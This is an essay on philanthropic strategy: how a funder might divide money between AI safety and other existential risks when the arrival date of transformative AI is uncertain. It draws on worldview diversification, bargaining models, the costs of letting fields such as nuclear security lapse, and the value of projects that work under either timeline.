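*Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. Doubts about a worldview may concern facts, morality, or how to handle uncertainty.

Karnofsky started with the case against his own policy. By the estimates he used, saving a year of human life through the best malaria charity cost about $100, while each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, the equivalent of a year of hen life cost about a cent. Someone who values hens and people equally should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times as good, and someone who values people a hundred times as much should still think them 100 times as good. Someone who gives hens no weight should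 think the campaigns worthless. The two causes are about equally good only if the right weight for hens falls in a narrow range, so one is probably far better than the other.

This suggests giving the whole budget to the best guess. Karnofsky agreed that a foundation has less reason than an investor to fear failure. But he thought any of several worldviews might look best after more careful thought, partly because each was rejected by intelligent people who knew the arguments for it. He therefore placed their expected value "in the same ballpark".

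He also expected returns to diminish quickly, guessing that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. An even split achieves 14 units, compared with 10 from putting everything into the best. Concentrating the budget does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

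Under the same guess about returns, the last section's funder, who saw a 30% chance of a late world, would put about 11% of the budget into risks other than AI, compared with 5% under square-root returns and 19% under logarithmic returns. But this is an ordinary expected-value argument, which supports splitting the money without giving any reason to keep the parts in separate budgets.

Karnofsky's argument from fairness gives a reason for separate budgets. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would support everyone's most important causes until returns diminished. By his figures, the rich person's own cause would achieve half as much as it otherwise could, while the other causes would gain far more.

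Karnofsky also saw practical benefits. A foundation with experienced staff in many fields can expand quickly in any of them if its views change, and can advise donors who have different priorities. It also learns more about its own judgment, because a foundation that makes only one kind of long-shot bet may have no successes even if it chooses well. He saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give useful feedback, and much less benefit in adding more people. This is a good reason to keep a small expert team on pandemics, but a weaker reason to reserve any particular share of the money for them.

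He did not recommend the policy to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Agents or beliefs

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy described how it might set budgets for three main worldviews. It would judge grants under one by their effect on the long-term future of civilisation, and under the other two by their benefits over roughly the next fifty years, either to people alone or to people and animals. Work on AI and work on pandemics both belonged mainly to the long-term worldview, so budgeting by worldview did not stop funding for one from displacing funding for the other.

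The update described treating a worldview either as a belief with a probability, which goes into an expected-value calculation with everything else, or as an imaginary agent with its own goals and a claim on part of the money.

Treating worldviews as beliefs causes trouble when they disagree about values. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to the view that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person, and a 90% chance to the view that chickens don't matter. If value is measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person on average, and chickens are so cheap to help that the funder would probably spend a great deal on them. If value is measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so people come first almost regardless of the probabilities. The choice of unit reverses the answer, even though the funder's beliefs are the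 same.

The simplest way to treat worldviews as agents is to give them equal budgets, which the update called "blunt and unprincipled". It suggested giving more to worldviews that seemed more plausible or had more at stake. If worldview A has an 80% chance of being right and worldview B a 20% chance, but B's best grants would be a thousand times as good if B were right, there is a case for giving B more than 20%. The foundation expected to compromise by moving money towards B, but less than a single expected-value calculation would imply.

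The imaginary agents could also make deals. Agents concerned with the long-term future might receive extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing rose above an agreed level, and give some up if it fell below another. Each side would then have more money when it could best use the money. The update also proposed honouring deals that the agents would have made before anyone knew which causes had the best opportunities.

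### What fixed budgets waste

Without such deals, separate budgets can leave every worldview worse off. Nuño Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that a funder's choices imply an exchange rate between causes. A funder who prefers 10 units of progress in cause A to 2 in cause B, but 3 units in B to 5 in A, values a unit of A at between 0.2 and 0.6 units of B. If the budgets stay fixed the next year while good grants become scarcer in one cause and more plentiful in the other, the funder's choices may imply a completely different rate.

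Suppose that an extra $1 million buys 3 units of AI safety or 1 unit of pandemic safety in 2027, and 1 unit of AI safety or 3 units of pandemic safety in 2028. The manager of the AI bucket values a unit of AI safety four times as highly as a unit of pandemic safety, and the manager of the pandemic bucket has the opposite view. The pandemic manager lends the AI manager $1 million in 2027 and gets it back in 2028.

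| | Change in AI safety | Change in pandemic safety | Gain by the AI manager's values | Gain by the pandemic manager's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +3 | −1 | +11 | −1 |
| 2028 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +11 |
| Both years | +2 | +2 | +10 | +10 |

Fixed budgets would lose this gain. Sempere accepts that trading would recover it, but considers trading a workaround for a flawed method. The exchange rate would depend partly on which side bargained better or was more stubborn. Sempere would rather have the funder decide how much it values progress in each cause, then move money until the last dollar spent on each does equal good. Sempere thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

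Sempere concedes that the estimates do not exist yet, and that they are most rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes most work on existential risk. The example also leaves out two advantages of stable budgets that the 2018 update noted: they let specialists plan ahead, and they spare staff who know one field well from having to compare every grant with those in other fields, which they can't easily do. A loan between buckets keeps most of that stability, so the objection is much stronger against forbidding trade between them than against having buckets.

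### Parliaments and markets

Philosophers have designed several versions of the imaginary negotiation, all for uncertainty about morality. In the moral parliament that Newberry and Ord describe in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote. In the version they tentatively favor, an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. The majority has a reason to compromise because a minority could win.

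Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For two theories A and B, the best agreement is the one that maximises

(*u*(A) − *d*(A))^*p*(A) × (*u*(B) − *d*(B))^*p*(B)

Here *u* is the value of the agreement according to each theory, *d* is the value of having no agreement, and *p* is the theory's probability. Suppose the probabilities are 60% and 40%, each theory favors a different charity, and *d* is zero for both. If theory A's charity receives a share *s* of the money, the product is proportional to *s*^0.6 × (1 − *s*)^0.4, which is greatest when *s* is 60%, so the donor should split the money in proportion to the probabilities.

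If, under each theory, its own charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other, a single expected-value calculation instead gives the whole budget to A's charity. A dollar for A's charity is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for B's is worth 2.6.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, prefer separate budgets. In their "moral marketplace", an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of the money and trades only if both sides gain. For example, a donor might be torn equally between a theory that favors more births and one that opposes all births. If the representatives spend separately, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both consider malaria nets less valuable than their first choice but better than nothing, so they agree to spend everything on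 nets.

Grants from separate budgets for short and long AI timelines could cancel out in a similar way. A manager who expected AI soon might fund a friendly company to build it first, while a manager who expected it late might fund campaigners to slow the whole industry. Both might agree to fund research on detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models instead.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the single calculation. Dividing the money 60 to 40 scores no higher under Nash's formula than tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, although few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss. The result can also depend on whether someone bargains over two decisions separately or together, so negotiating over each year's budget may produce a different division from negotiating over a decade's.

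Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets donors compare these methods. Users choose worldviews, give each a number of delegates, and select a rule for dividing money among 19 hypothetical projects. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of delegates. The organisation tested the tool on nine projects covering global health, animals and catastrophic risks, using a parliament based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists. Following the most popular worldview sent the money to catastrophic risks. Maximising expected value across the worldviews favoured AI and shrimp welfare, while the marketplace and Nash's formula spread the money most widely.

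The delegates in this tool differ in their values and attitudes to risk. Users can change a project's chance of success and the size of its effects separately from the delegates. A belief about when AI will arrive would fit most naturally among these project features. The designers thought such factual questions mattered at least as much as moral ones for the worldviews popular among effective altruists.

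### Whether a timeline deserves its own bucket

The date of transformative AI is a question of fact, and people who disagree about it can still agree on how bad extinction would be. A percentage point of extinction risk is the same unit whether AI comes early or late, so the problem of choosing between people and chickens as the unit does not arise. The veil-of-ignorance argument also loses its force, because people who share values but expect AI at different dates have no need to promise one another money. They would do better to pool their evidence and fund whatever it favors.

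In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd defends proportional budgets for moral uncertainty but regards them as a likely bias elsewhere, including on questions of fact. Investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into shares. Funders who divide money among timeline buckets can make the same mistake. A funder with one bucket for early AI and one for late AI might give half to each. If the funder split the late-AI bucket into delay by treaty, technical plateau and war, equal shares would give late AI three quarters.

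Opinions about dates often come with other opinions, which is one reason to want a bucket anyway. Someone who expects AI in 2028 may also trust trend lines and reports from inside the companies, expect a sudden takeoff once AI does its own research, and care most about future generations. Someone who expects it in 2050 may want to see effects across the whole economy first, expect gradual change, and prefer work with measurable results. A 30% probability captures very little of that disagreement. The 2018 update made a similar point about people who distrust speculation about the distant future. Putting their doubts into a speculative calculation assumes that they are wrong about the method.

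This is a good argument for a bucket based on values or standards of evidence, but not for one based on a date. The philosopher Richard Chappell has proposed redrawing Open Philanthropy's worldviews in roughly this way. His buckets would cover reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capabilities, and high-impact long shots. The choice between the last two depends largely on how far a funder trusts explicit estimates of expected value. Chappell placed pandemic preparedness somewhere between them, judging it much more robust than AI work but lower in expected value.

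Under the 2018 scheme, pandemic work had to compete with AI work in the same bucket. Chappell's scheme could give it a claim on some money that AI forecasts would not affect. But the bucket labels also influence who gets funded. One reader pointed out that a bucket for increasing human capacity should favor people with good prospects over the very poor, which many supporters of global health charities would dislike.

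Members of a community can also share a mistake, and separate budgets may limit the damage. Ten colleagues who all give early AI a 90% probability may be relying on the same METR report. If it misleads them, the error won't average out over many grants, because it affects every grant that relies on their timeline. Lloyd makes a similar point about moral theories, observing that someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to balance, whereas a mistaken theory is wrong every time the same choice comes up.

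A funder who suspects a shared mistake can lower the 90% probability to 70% and still use one calculation. Separate budgets, however, are harder to change quickly. A funder who recalculated the budget with each swing in the Metaculus forecast would have cut programmes and then tried to restart them.

The most serious worry is that one doubtful estimate can lead to nearly the whole budget going to AI. With square-root returns and the weights from the last section, risks other than AI get 5% of the money. If somebody estimates that all work does ten times as much good in early worlds as those weights imply, the share falls to about 1%. Leverage estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Allowing for doubt doesn't necessarily help, because a 10% chance that the multiplier is 100 and a 90% chance that it is 1 still give an expected multiplier of about 11.

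A minimum share for other risks offers some protection. If AI came early, giving them 5% of the budget instead of 1% would do about as much damage as cutting the whole budget by 2%. If AI came late, it would help as much as increasing the budget by about 17%. A funder can justify this minimum by accepting that the estimates may be badly wrong, without a theory of rival agents, and can still use one calculation to allocate the rest of the money.

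### One funder, three methods

Suppose a funder has $100 million, gives early worlds a 70% chance and late worlds 30%, and has no other donors to consider. The weights are again 10 for AI work and 1 for other risks in an early world, and 4 for each in a late world, and returns are logarithmic.

With fixed buckets, one manager is certain that AI will come early and controls $70 million, and the other is certain that it will come late and controls $30 million. The early manager would like other risks to receive 9% of all the money, and the late manager would like them to receive 50%. Each can see what the other is doing, so the early manager spends only on AI and the late manager only on other risks. Other risks therefore get 30%. (If each manager ignored the other, they would get 21%.)

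Trading between the managers doesn't change this, because moving a dollar from one cause to the other helps one manager's plan and harms the other's. A single expected-value calculation allocates 19% of the budget to other risks.

The results differ because the buckets reflect how likely each world is, but not how much the funder's work can achieve there. If all work did three times as much good in early worlds, the single calculation would reduce the share of the budget for other risks to 13%. If all work instead did ten times as much good in late worlds, it would raise that share to 40%. The buckets would keep the share at 30% in both cases.

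Trading becomes useful if the funder expects more money later. Suppose another $100 million will arrive in 2032, too late to do any good in an early world, and the funder has promised the managers the same shares of it. The early manager expects that money to be worthless and will exchange it for money now. The late manager gives the early manager $20 million today in return for $40 million in 2032.

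| Method | Other risks' share of a single budget | Share of the first of two budgets | Share of the second budget if AI is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buckets | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Buckets that trade | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| One calculation | 19% | 9% | 91% |

The last row assumes that, if AI is late, a dollar does as much good in 2032 as it does now. The funder can then plan the first budget as if AI were certain to come early, and correct the balance afterwards. If AI is late, each cause will have received $100 million by the end of the second budget.

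Trading brings the buckets close to this result, but only because the funder promised 70% of the 2032 money to a manager whose forecast would have failed by then. Lloyd argues that people should not let beliefs they have abandoned determine what they do. By that principle, the funder should cancel the early manager's share in 2032. The late manager would then control the whole second budget with or without a deal, and would have little reason to lend anything now. The imaginary parties in Lloyd's model might still trade, because they assume that their contracts will hold, but real managers could foresee the cancellation. A timeline forecast can be proved wrong when a date passes, but most moral theories cannot, which is another reason to treat the two differently.

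The single calculation also has a weakness here, because it relies on being able to catch up on other risks later. If a dollar spent on those risks in 2032 did half as much good as one spent today, their share of the first budget would rise only from 9% to about 10%. If it did no good because the people and organisations had gone, their share would rise to 20%.

### What Coefficient Giving says now

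Coefficient Giving still divides its money among worldviews. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which cover global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and a concern for welfare that includes animals. None is defined by when AI is expected to arrive. The foundation still gives diminishing returns and the ability to change direction as its reasons, and still thinks that smaller donors, or those with a strong conviction, may sensibly concentrate on one area.

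Its main argument is now that some values have no common scale, so it divides money largely according to how credible each worldview seems. It accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It has no precise formula for the shares and might choose differently if it decided that one worldview was overwhelmingly better.

In practice, one team at Coefficient Giving works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The other AI teams each cover a subject and "hedge across different possible timelines". The head of grantmaking for both AI safety and biosecurity, whose own timelines have shortened, thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. Because preparation for later dates is spread across the other teams, an outsider can't easily see how large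 the hedge is.

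## What it costs to let a field lapse and rebuild it

A funder can concentrate on AI now and return to the other risks later only if people are still working on those risks when the money comes back. A field may not return to its former state when a funder restores the money it cut. This is called hysteresis, and it has several causes that tend to reinforce one another.

### How a field comes apart

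Experienced people often leave first, because other employers want them, and much of what they know leaves with them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses a distinction from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi between explicit knowledge, which can be recorded in documents and computer files, and tacit knowledge, which has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be. For example, most people can ride a bicycle, but few could write instructions that would teach someone else to do it.

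Replacing specialists takes years even when money is plentiful. In interviews reported in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, American nuclear weapons designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. If training a pandemic or arms control expert takes as long, funding restored in 2032 would not produce experienced experts until about 2040.

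Institutions also close, which removes the junior posts where newcomers would have learned. Students see fewer jobs and choose other subjects. Contacts between officials lapse as well. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty until March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the visits. The visits had not resumed by February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. A new expert can read the treaty in a day but needs far longer to get to know the people on the other side.

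### Decisions that are costly to reverse

Companies face a similar problem when they consider closing a factory they might want again. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays once to enter a market and again to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry, and leave only when the price falls below its running costs minus interest on the cost of exit.

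Suppose a factory costs $10 million a year to run, $50 million to open and $20 million to close, and interest is 5%. An owner who expected revenue to stay constant would open the factory if it could earn more than $12.5 million a year, but would close it only if it earned less than $9 million. Between those figures, the owner would leave the factory as it is, whether open or closed. Uncertainty widens the gap, because revenue may recover if the owner waits. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) found a significant gap even when the unrecoverable costs were small, and observed that it helps to explain why firms keep operating at a loss for long periods.

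The chance that a field will be needed matters to a funder as price does to a firm, and it changes with AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. A funder who closed and reopened programmes each time would pay the costs of both exit and entry for little benefit. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that higher unrecoverable costs tend to widen the range in which a firm should do nothing, while longer-lasting shocks make established firms more likely to leave. A funder who thinks the recent shift towards early AI is permanent therefore has a better reason to cut than one who expects it to reverse.

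### A break-even rule

Let *U* be the total cost of keeping a field alive, *p* the chance that it will be needed later, *R* the cost of rebuilding it, and *H* the harm done while it is missing. Keeping the field is worthwhile if

*U* < *p* × (*R* + *H*)

A hypothetical field costs $10 million a year to maintain for ten years, or $100 million in all. If the field lapsed, in a late world rebuilding it would cost $150 million and its absence would do $250 million of harm. Maintaining the field is worthwhile if $100 million is less than *p* × $400 million, where *p* is the chance of a late world, so *p* must be above 25%.

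Discounting raises this threshold because the upkeep comes before the savings. At 5% a year, it rises to 31% if the whole $400 million falls in year ten. But the funder can stop paying for upkeep once AI arrives, which lowers the threshold. If AI arrives after five years in every scenario where it comes early, upkeep in those scenarios costs only $50 million, and the threshold without discounting falls to 14%.

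The alternative use of the money matters more. If every dollar of upkeep would have done two dollars' worth of good in AI safety, the real cost is $200 million and the threshold is 50%. The rule addresses the claim that AI undercuts other work, but a funder still has to ask whether AI safety is a better use of the money. The field's other supporters also matter, because a grant doesn't help preserve the field if it only replaces money that someone else would have given.

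Keeping a small core team can greatly reduce the cost of letting a field lapse. Suppose $2 million a year would keep a few experts working and preserve their records, contacts and a place to train newcomers. If the field had to expand again, rebuilding from this core would cost $60 million instead of $150 million, and the harm in the meantime would be $100 million instead of $250 million.

| Chance of a late world | Expected cost of closing the field | Expected cost of a core team | Cost of keeping the whole field |
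|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | $28 million | $100 million |
| 30% | $120 million | $68 million | $100 million |
| 60% | $240 million | $116 million | $100 million |

Keeping a core team is better than closing the field when the chance of late AI is above about 8%. Keeping the whole field is better than keeping the core only when that chance is above 50%, because the extra $80 million of upkeep saves a further $160 million at most. So at the 29% chance of late AI that came from giving most weight to the early forecasters, keeping the core team is the best choice. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the first few people preserve more per dollar than the rest. It doesn't hold if the team is too small to do real work, or if the field depends on a factory rather than on people.

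The harm done while a field is inactive is usually the hardest to estimate. If a funder closes a pandemic programme in 2027, accepts in 2031 that AI is taking longer than expected, and then needs five years to train people, the gap lasts nine years. If the programme would have halved an existential risk of 0.1% a year, the gap adds about 0.45 percentage points of risk, while fifty years of uninterrupted work would have removed about 2.5 points. The funder loses 18% of the programme's value if the field recovers fully and all of it if the field never recovers, so the main thing to find out is how well fields recover.

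### Losing and recreating Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990 and dismantled the plant, keeping only a small pilot plant for test batches. In 2000 it needed more Fogbank to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The NNSA, which maintains the warheads, recognised the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, money for the pilot plant went to other programmes, and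 the agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

In March 2007 the final batches had problems. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the trouble cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. (A commonly repeated total of $92 million counts the substitute twice.)

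The NNSA disputed part of this account. In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe but agreed that losing experienced staff had made it harder to build a new plant. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Both accounts are consistent with the written recipe being complete but not sufficient on its own.

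The engineers eventually traced the fault to an impurity that the original process had left in the material. A later step depended on the impurity, and modern purification made the product worse by removing more of it. Better records would not have helped, because the people who wrote them didn't know the impurity mattered. Once the new team understood the cause, it added the impurity deliberately and controlled the process better than its predecessors had.

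The costs in the Fogbank case are less one-sided than people often suggest when they cite it as a warning against ever closing anything. If keeping the old plant ready had cost $8 million a year, a third of what the assembly plant spent on standby in 2008, ten years would have cost $80 million, more than the whole overrun. This comparison leaves out the price of the new plant and the Navy's difficulties, so closing the old one could still have been a mistake. The agency's clearer mistakes, which would have cost less to avoid, were failing to interview the staff before they retired and failing to use the pilot plant it already had.

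### How far tacit knowledge goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all the designers of nuclear weapons died without training successors, the weapons would be partly "uninvented", and later generations would have to repeat much of the original work. Their best evidence, given in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is the Soviet programme. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but copying the bomb still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

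The Soviets spent some of those years producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't account for all of the time. But they also had to repeat most of the experiments and learn to cast large, flawless pieces of explosive. The Americans had been just as surprised by how much work was needed. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 38 scientists and assistants, but the laboratory's technical staff grew to about 3,000.

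MacKenzie acknowledges that the interviews need "a pinch of salt". Many of the designers were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only experienced people could practise their craft gave them a good argument for continuing to test. One of them had tried to write the knowledge down in a secret textbook and given up. Some evidence also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Every country's first bomb test seems to have worked, usually without much help from people who had done it before, and crude weapons need less judgment than advanced ones.

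So capable people with money can recreate lost knowledge, and the main effect of losing it is years of delay. Whether that delay is bad depends on the field. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as a goal for disarmers, since it would make returning to nuclear weapons harder. A funder of arms control, by contrast, worries about losing expertise in its own field.

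### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security is the clearest case of a large donor leaving an existential-risk field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support for organisations outside government at $100 million between 2015 and 2020, on top of $460 million over the previous three decades. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after spending a final $30 million over three years.

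The foundation made this decision for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2015 it had set out to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to this goal, although the board saw significant evidence that the foundation's grantees were having an effect. The outside evaluation the foundation had commissioned was not meant to judge the wider field.

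*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, June 2022) estimated that private donors had been giving about $47 million a year to the field, including $15 million from MacArthur. MacArthur put its own share nearer 45%. Another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma forecast a gap of only $5 million after 2023. A later estimate that circulated among effective altruists showed yearly funding falling from $50 million to $30 million. The two estimates may count different grants, but they suggest that replacement money arrived more slowly than Toma had expected.

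The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) reports that five funders launched a joint fund of up to $10.2 million in April 2025, partly to train new experts. That is less than MacArthur used to give in a single year. Carnegie is now the largest remaining philanthropic funder of this work.

Toma predicted, with very high confidence, a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain." Toma had spent more than fifteen years in philanthropy and was arguing for new donors. Nobody seems to have counted how many experts left. The grantees interviewed in early 2024 for Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* said that nuclear security was in the most trouble of the fields MacArthur was leaving, and that foundation staff had helped them look for other money. MacArthur gave three years' notice and a final round of grants,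 so its exit probably did less damage than a sudden one would have.

Toma also saw an opportunity, because a crisis can force weak organisations to merge or close. Some donors keep such organisations on what Toma called "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but not to achieve much. This is a fair reason not to preserve every organisation in a field, but a funding crisis doesn't select for quality. The groups most at risk after MacArthur left were those with few other large donors, and they may have included some of the best.

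The timing shows how badly a funder can misjudge when a field will be needed. Russia invaded Ukraine about a year after the announcement and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The American government still employed many nuclear experts and spent $63.4 billion a year on its nuclear forces, by Toma's figure, so technical knowledge was in little danger of being lost. But fewer people were paid to question that spending and propose alternatives.

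### Epidemic budgets and small institutes

Governments often raise preparedness budgets after an emergency and let them fall once it has passed. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the main American grant for local health emergencies rose to about $940 million a year. By 2020 it was about $675 million, and inflation had reduced its value further. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding. By early 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was preparing to scale back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries because the funding was running out.

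Temporary funding is a poor way to build a field, because the people it pays for leave when it ends. By 2016, a research group in Texas had made a vaccine against SARS, a close relative of Covid, but could not find funding to test it in people. Nobody knows whether it would have worked against Covid, but the tests would have taught researchers something useful about coronavirus vaccines. The link between the budget cuts and the poor response in 2020 is harder to show. The United States did badly even though a 2019 index had ranked it the best-prepared country in the world, so political decisions probably mattered at least as much as money.

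Existential-risk institutes can close for reasons other than a lack of money. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had barred it from hiring or raising funds from 2020, and then chose not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The field kept most of the people, because by then AI companies and newer research groups were eager to hire them, but it lost a place where philosophers and scientists could spend years on questions that few other employers would pay for. One of the institute's teams, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already become independent.

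The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on how to feed people if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption ruins harvests. In April 2025 it appealed for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its programmes. That is 40% of the annual cost of the core team in the invented example. ALLFED's researchers could find other jobs, but hardly any of those jobs would involve the same problem.

### Fields that grew quickly

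The growth of AI safety is good evidence that money and public interest can create expertise quickly. McAleese, whose model of delay appeared earlier, estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Such rapid growth may make it seem harmless to let a field shrink.

But AI safety had the unusual advantage that companies and universities had already trained tens of thousands of people in machine learning, and a programmer could move into safety research in months. Virologists in the drug industry could move into pandemic defence in much the same way. Nuclear arms control has fewer potential recruits, mostly retired officials and government scientists, and work on feeding people after a catastrophe has almost none. A funder can therefore let a field shrink more safely if a neighbouring industry trains people in the same skills.

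Companies developed Covid vaccines in less than a year because the slow research was already done. Billions of dollars in public money helped by paying for trials and factories, but couldn't have bought twenty years of earlier research in 2020. Government scientists had spent years learning how to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The biochemist Katalin Karikó had kept working on messenger RNA after her university demoted her in 1995 for failing to win grants. When Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna and its government partners designed a vaccine within days.

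Most AI researchers abandoned neural networks around 1970, returned to them in the 1980s, and lost interest again in the 1990s. A small group kept working on them, with help from a modest Canadian research programme that began in 2004, and their methods became dominant in AI after 2012. So a field can recover fully from a collapse, but this recovery took decades and started from a core of researchers who still had funding. Other fields never recover because nobody needs them, which has so far been true of work on the risks of nanotechnology.

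One person can usually switch from short-term to long-term career plans more easily than the reverse. A researcher who tests AI models until 2031 can retrain in biosecurity if somebody is there to teach it. If a whole community has made the same choice, there may be no teachers, and the first recruits will have to work out what their predecessors knew. The ease of switching is therefore a reason to ask many people, but not all, to prepare for AI arriving early.

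### Whether AI could replace lost experts

AI could make rebuilding cheaper. It can organise old archives, record what specialists know before they retire, and tutor newcomers at any hour. It could also make some lost knowledge unnecessary, as better computing did in the Fogbank case. GAO notes that in 2000, Los Alamos's simulations were too crude to prove that a substitute material would behave like Fogbank. By 2007 they had improved enough to make a substitute credible.

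In the invented example, halving only the rebuilding cost raises the break-even chance from 25% to 31%. If AI also halves the harm during the gap, by making new experts useful sooner, the break-even chance rises to 50%. But the same tools could make a small team more productive today. If they also halve the cost of upkeep, the break-even chance returns to 25%.

AI is least likely to help with what was never recorded. The Fogbank documents did not mention the impurity, so a model trained on them could not have reported it, though it might have helped engineers find it faster. AI also cannot take over a diplomat's friendships or a health ministry's trust. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still runs a research centre that preserves its historical records and is changing how it teaches weapons work to new staff. Companies' models refuse many questions about pathogens and weapons, so experts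 on those risks would need special access to use AI as a store of their field's past knowledge. A model that could supply all the missing skills would be dangerous if misused, because the difficulty of learning them is part of what protects people now.

How much AI could help would also depend on why transformative AI was late. If progress had hit a technical plateau, experts could keep using today's models. A war that destroyed the chip factories would make computing power scarce just when governments needed to rebuild food supplies and health services. To prepare for such a war, a funder would do better to keep some of the field's people.

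## Projects that pay off whether AI comes early or late

A small core team keeps a field ready to act later. Other projects can start protecting people within a year or two, so they may do some good even if AI arrives soon, and they remain useful if it doesn't. A funder can identify these projects by asking how soon the benefits begin, how long they last, and whether they would continue after transformative AI arrives.

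### Measuring the lag

Ord's five-year book project is the simplest example. With a one in five chance that AI arrives before the book is finished, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord also worried before writing *The Precipice* that AI might come too soon, but he had enough time.

That calculation assumes the whole benefit comes in year five. But a stockpile or warning system does some good every year, so its value depends on how many years it works before AI arrives.

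Suppose transformative AI has a constant hazard rate of λ a year. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). If a project starts working after a lag of *L* years and becomes useless when AI arrives, adding up those chances from year *L* onwards gives the expected years of benefit:

e^(−λ*L*)/λ

The hazard rate is 0.693 divided by the median wait, so a median of 12 years means about 5.8% a year and a median of 4 years means about 17%.

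| Lag before the project works | Expected years of benefit, median wait 12 years | Expected years of benefit, median wait 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| 3 years | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 years | 9.7 | 1.0 |

When the median moves from long to short, the ten-year project loses about 90% of its value and the three-year project loses 76%. Even a project that works immediately loses two thirds, because AI cuts off its later years. Speed therefore raises a project's value relative to slower projects much more than relative to AI work.

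Projects that wear out anyway have less to lose. If the benefits last *D* years at most, the formula becomes

e^(−λ*L*) × (1 − e^(−λ*D*))/λ

A project with no lag and a ten-year life has an expected benefit of 7.6 years under the long median timeline and 4.8 years under the short one, a loss of only 37%. The loss is small because a short-lived project, such as a stockpile that expires in 2037, would not protect anyone in 2050 even if AI came late.

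### What a constant hazard leaves out

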